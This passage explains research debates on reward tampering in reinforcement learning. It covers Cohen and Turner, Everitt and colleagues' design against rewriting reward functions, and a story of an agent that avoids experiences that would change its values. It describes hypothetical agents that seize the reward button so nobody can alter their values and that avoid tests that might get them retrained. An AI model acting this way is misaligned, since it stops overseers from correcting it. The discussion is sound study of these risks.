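Cohen answered that an agent that refines its idea of success by observing its reward, and then pursues success, is deliberately optimizing reward, whatever its deeper motive. This applies most clearly to an agent like AIXI, which chooses actions by the reward it predicts and so is designed to pursue reward. The opposing position applies most clearly to an agent whose training only adjusts the probabilities of its actions, since what it pursues has to be determined empirically.

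Agents can also be designed to have less incentive to tamper with their reward functions. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes agents that use their current reward function to evaluate possible futures. If a robot's current function rewards deliveries, the robot gives a low score to a future in which it has rewritten the function and delivers nothing. This removes the reason to rewrite the function, but does not ensure that the function was right to begin with.

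Even if Turner is right, the agent might interfere with its reward for other reasons. Quintin Pope, who has argued for views similar to Turner's, suggested that an AI would probably try to control the button that delivers reward so that nobody could use it to change its values.

### Avoiding experiences that would change the agent's values

The dispute also concerns whether an agent would ever try the actions that could turn it into a reward seeker. A forum participant wrote a story, which Turner edited slightly and accepted as plausible, about an agent that people reward for winning their approval. Partway through training, its honest behaviour earns approval, so it becomes inclined to be honest. Later it recognizes that tricking a person would also earn approval, but would make it more inclined to trick people in future, so it stays well away from doing so.

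Random exploration is unlikely to defeat this strategy if deception takes many steps, just as it seldom gets a robot to the end of a long corridor. A more directed method might discover deception, but in the story it uses the agent's own values to choose what to explore, and those values count against deception.

The story's writer doubted it, because training in a complicated environment should also reinforce a general habit of trying new things in case they are good. That habit would push the agent towards whatever earns the most reward, including manipulation. Turner replied that the habit would become more selective over time. An agent that noticed its values had changed for the worse would probably treat this as a bad result and learn to avoid new things likely to have the same effect. Turner's example was being curious about mathematics and art but not about a life of crime.

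Another participant objected to the story's claim that directed exploration would depend on the agent's own values, calling it plausible but overconfident. This participant expected advanced agents to rely on deliberate experiments and thought researchers still understand exploration poorly. The participants argued mostly from human psychology, and none reported an experiment on an agent that could recognize how its training would change it.

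An agent that avoids changes to its values would protect bad values as well as good ones. If the delivery robot's goal were to reach the last office, it would have a reason to avoid any test that might lead engineers to retrain it. Hubinger's 2019 post described an agent that is instead indifferent to changes in its goal and looks for information that would help people correct it. Such a robot would read the name plates and report that they did not match its usual destination, even though the report might lead engineers to change its goal.
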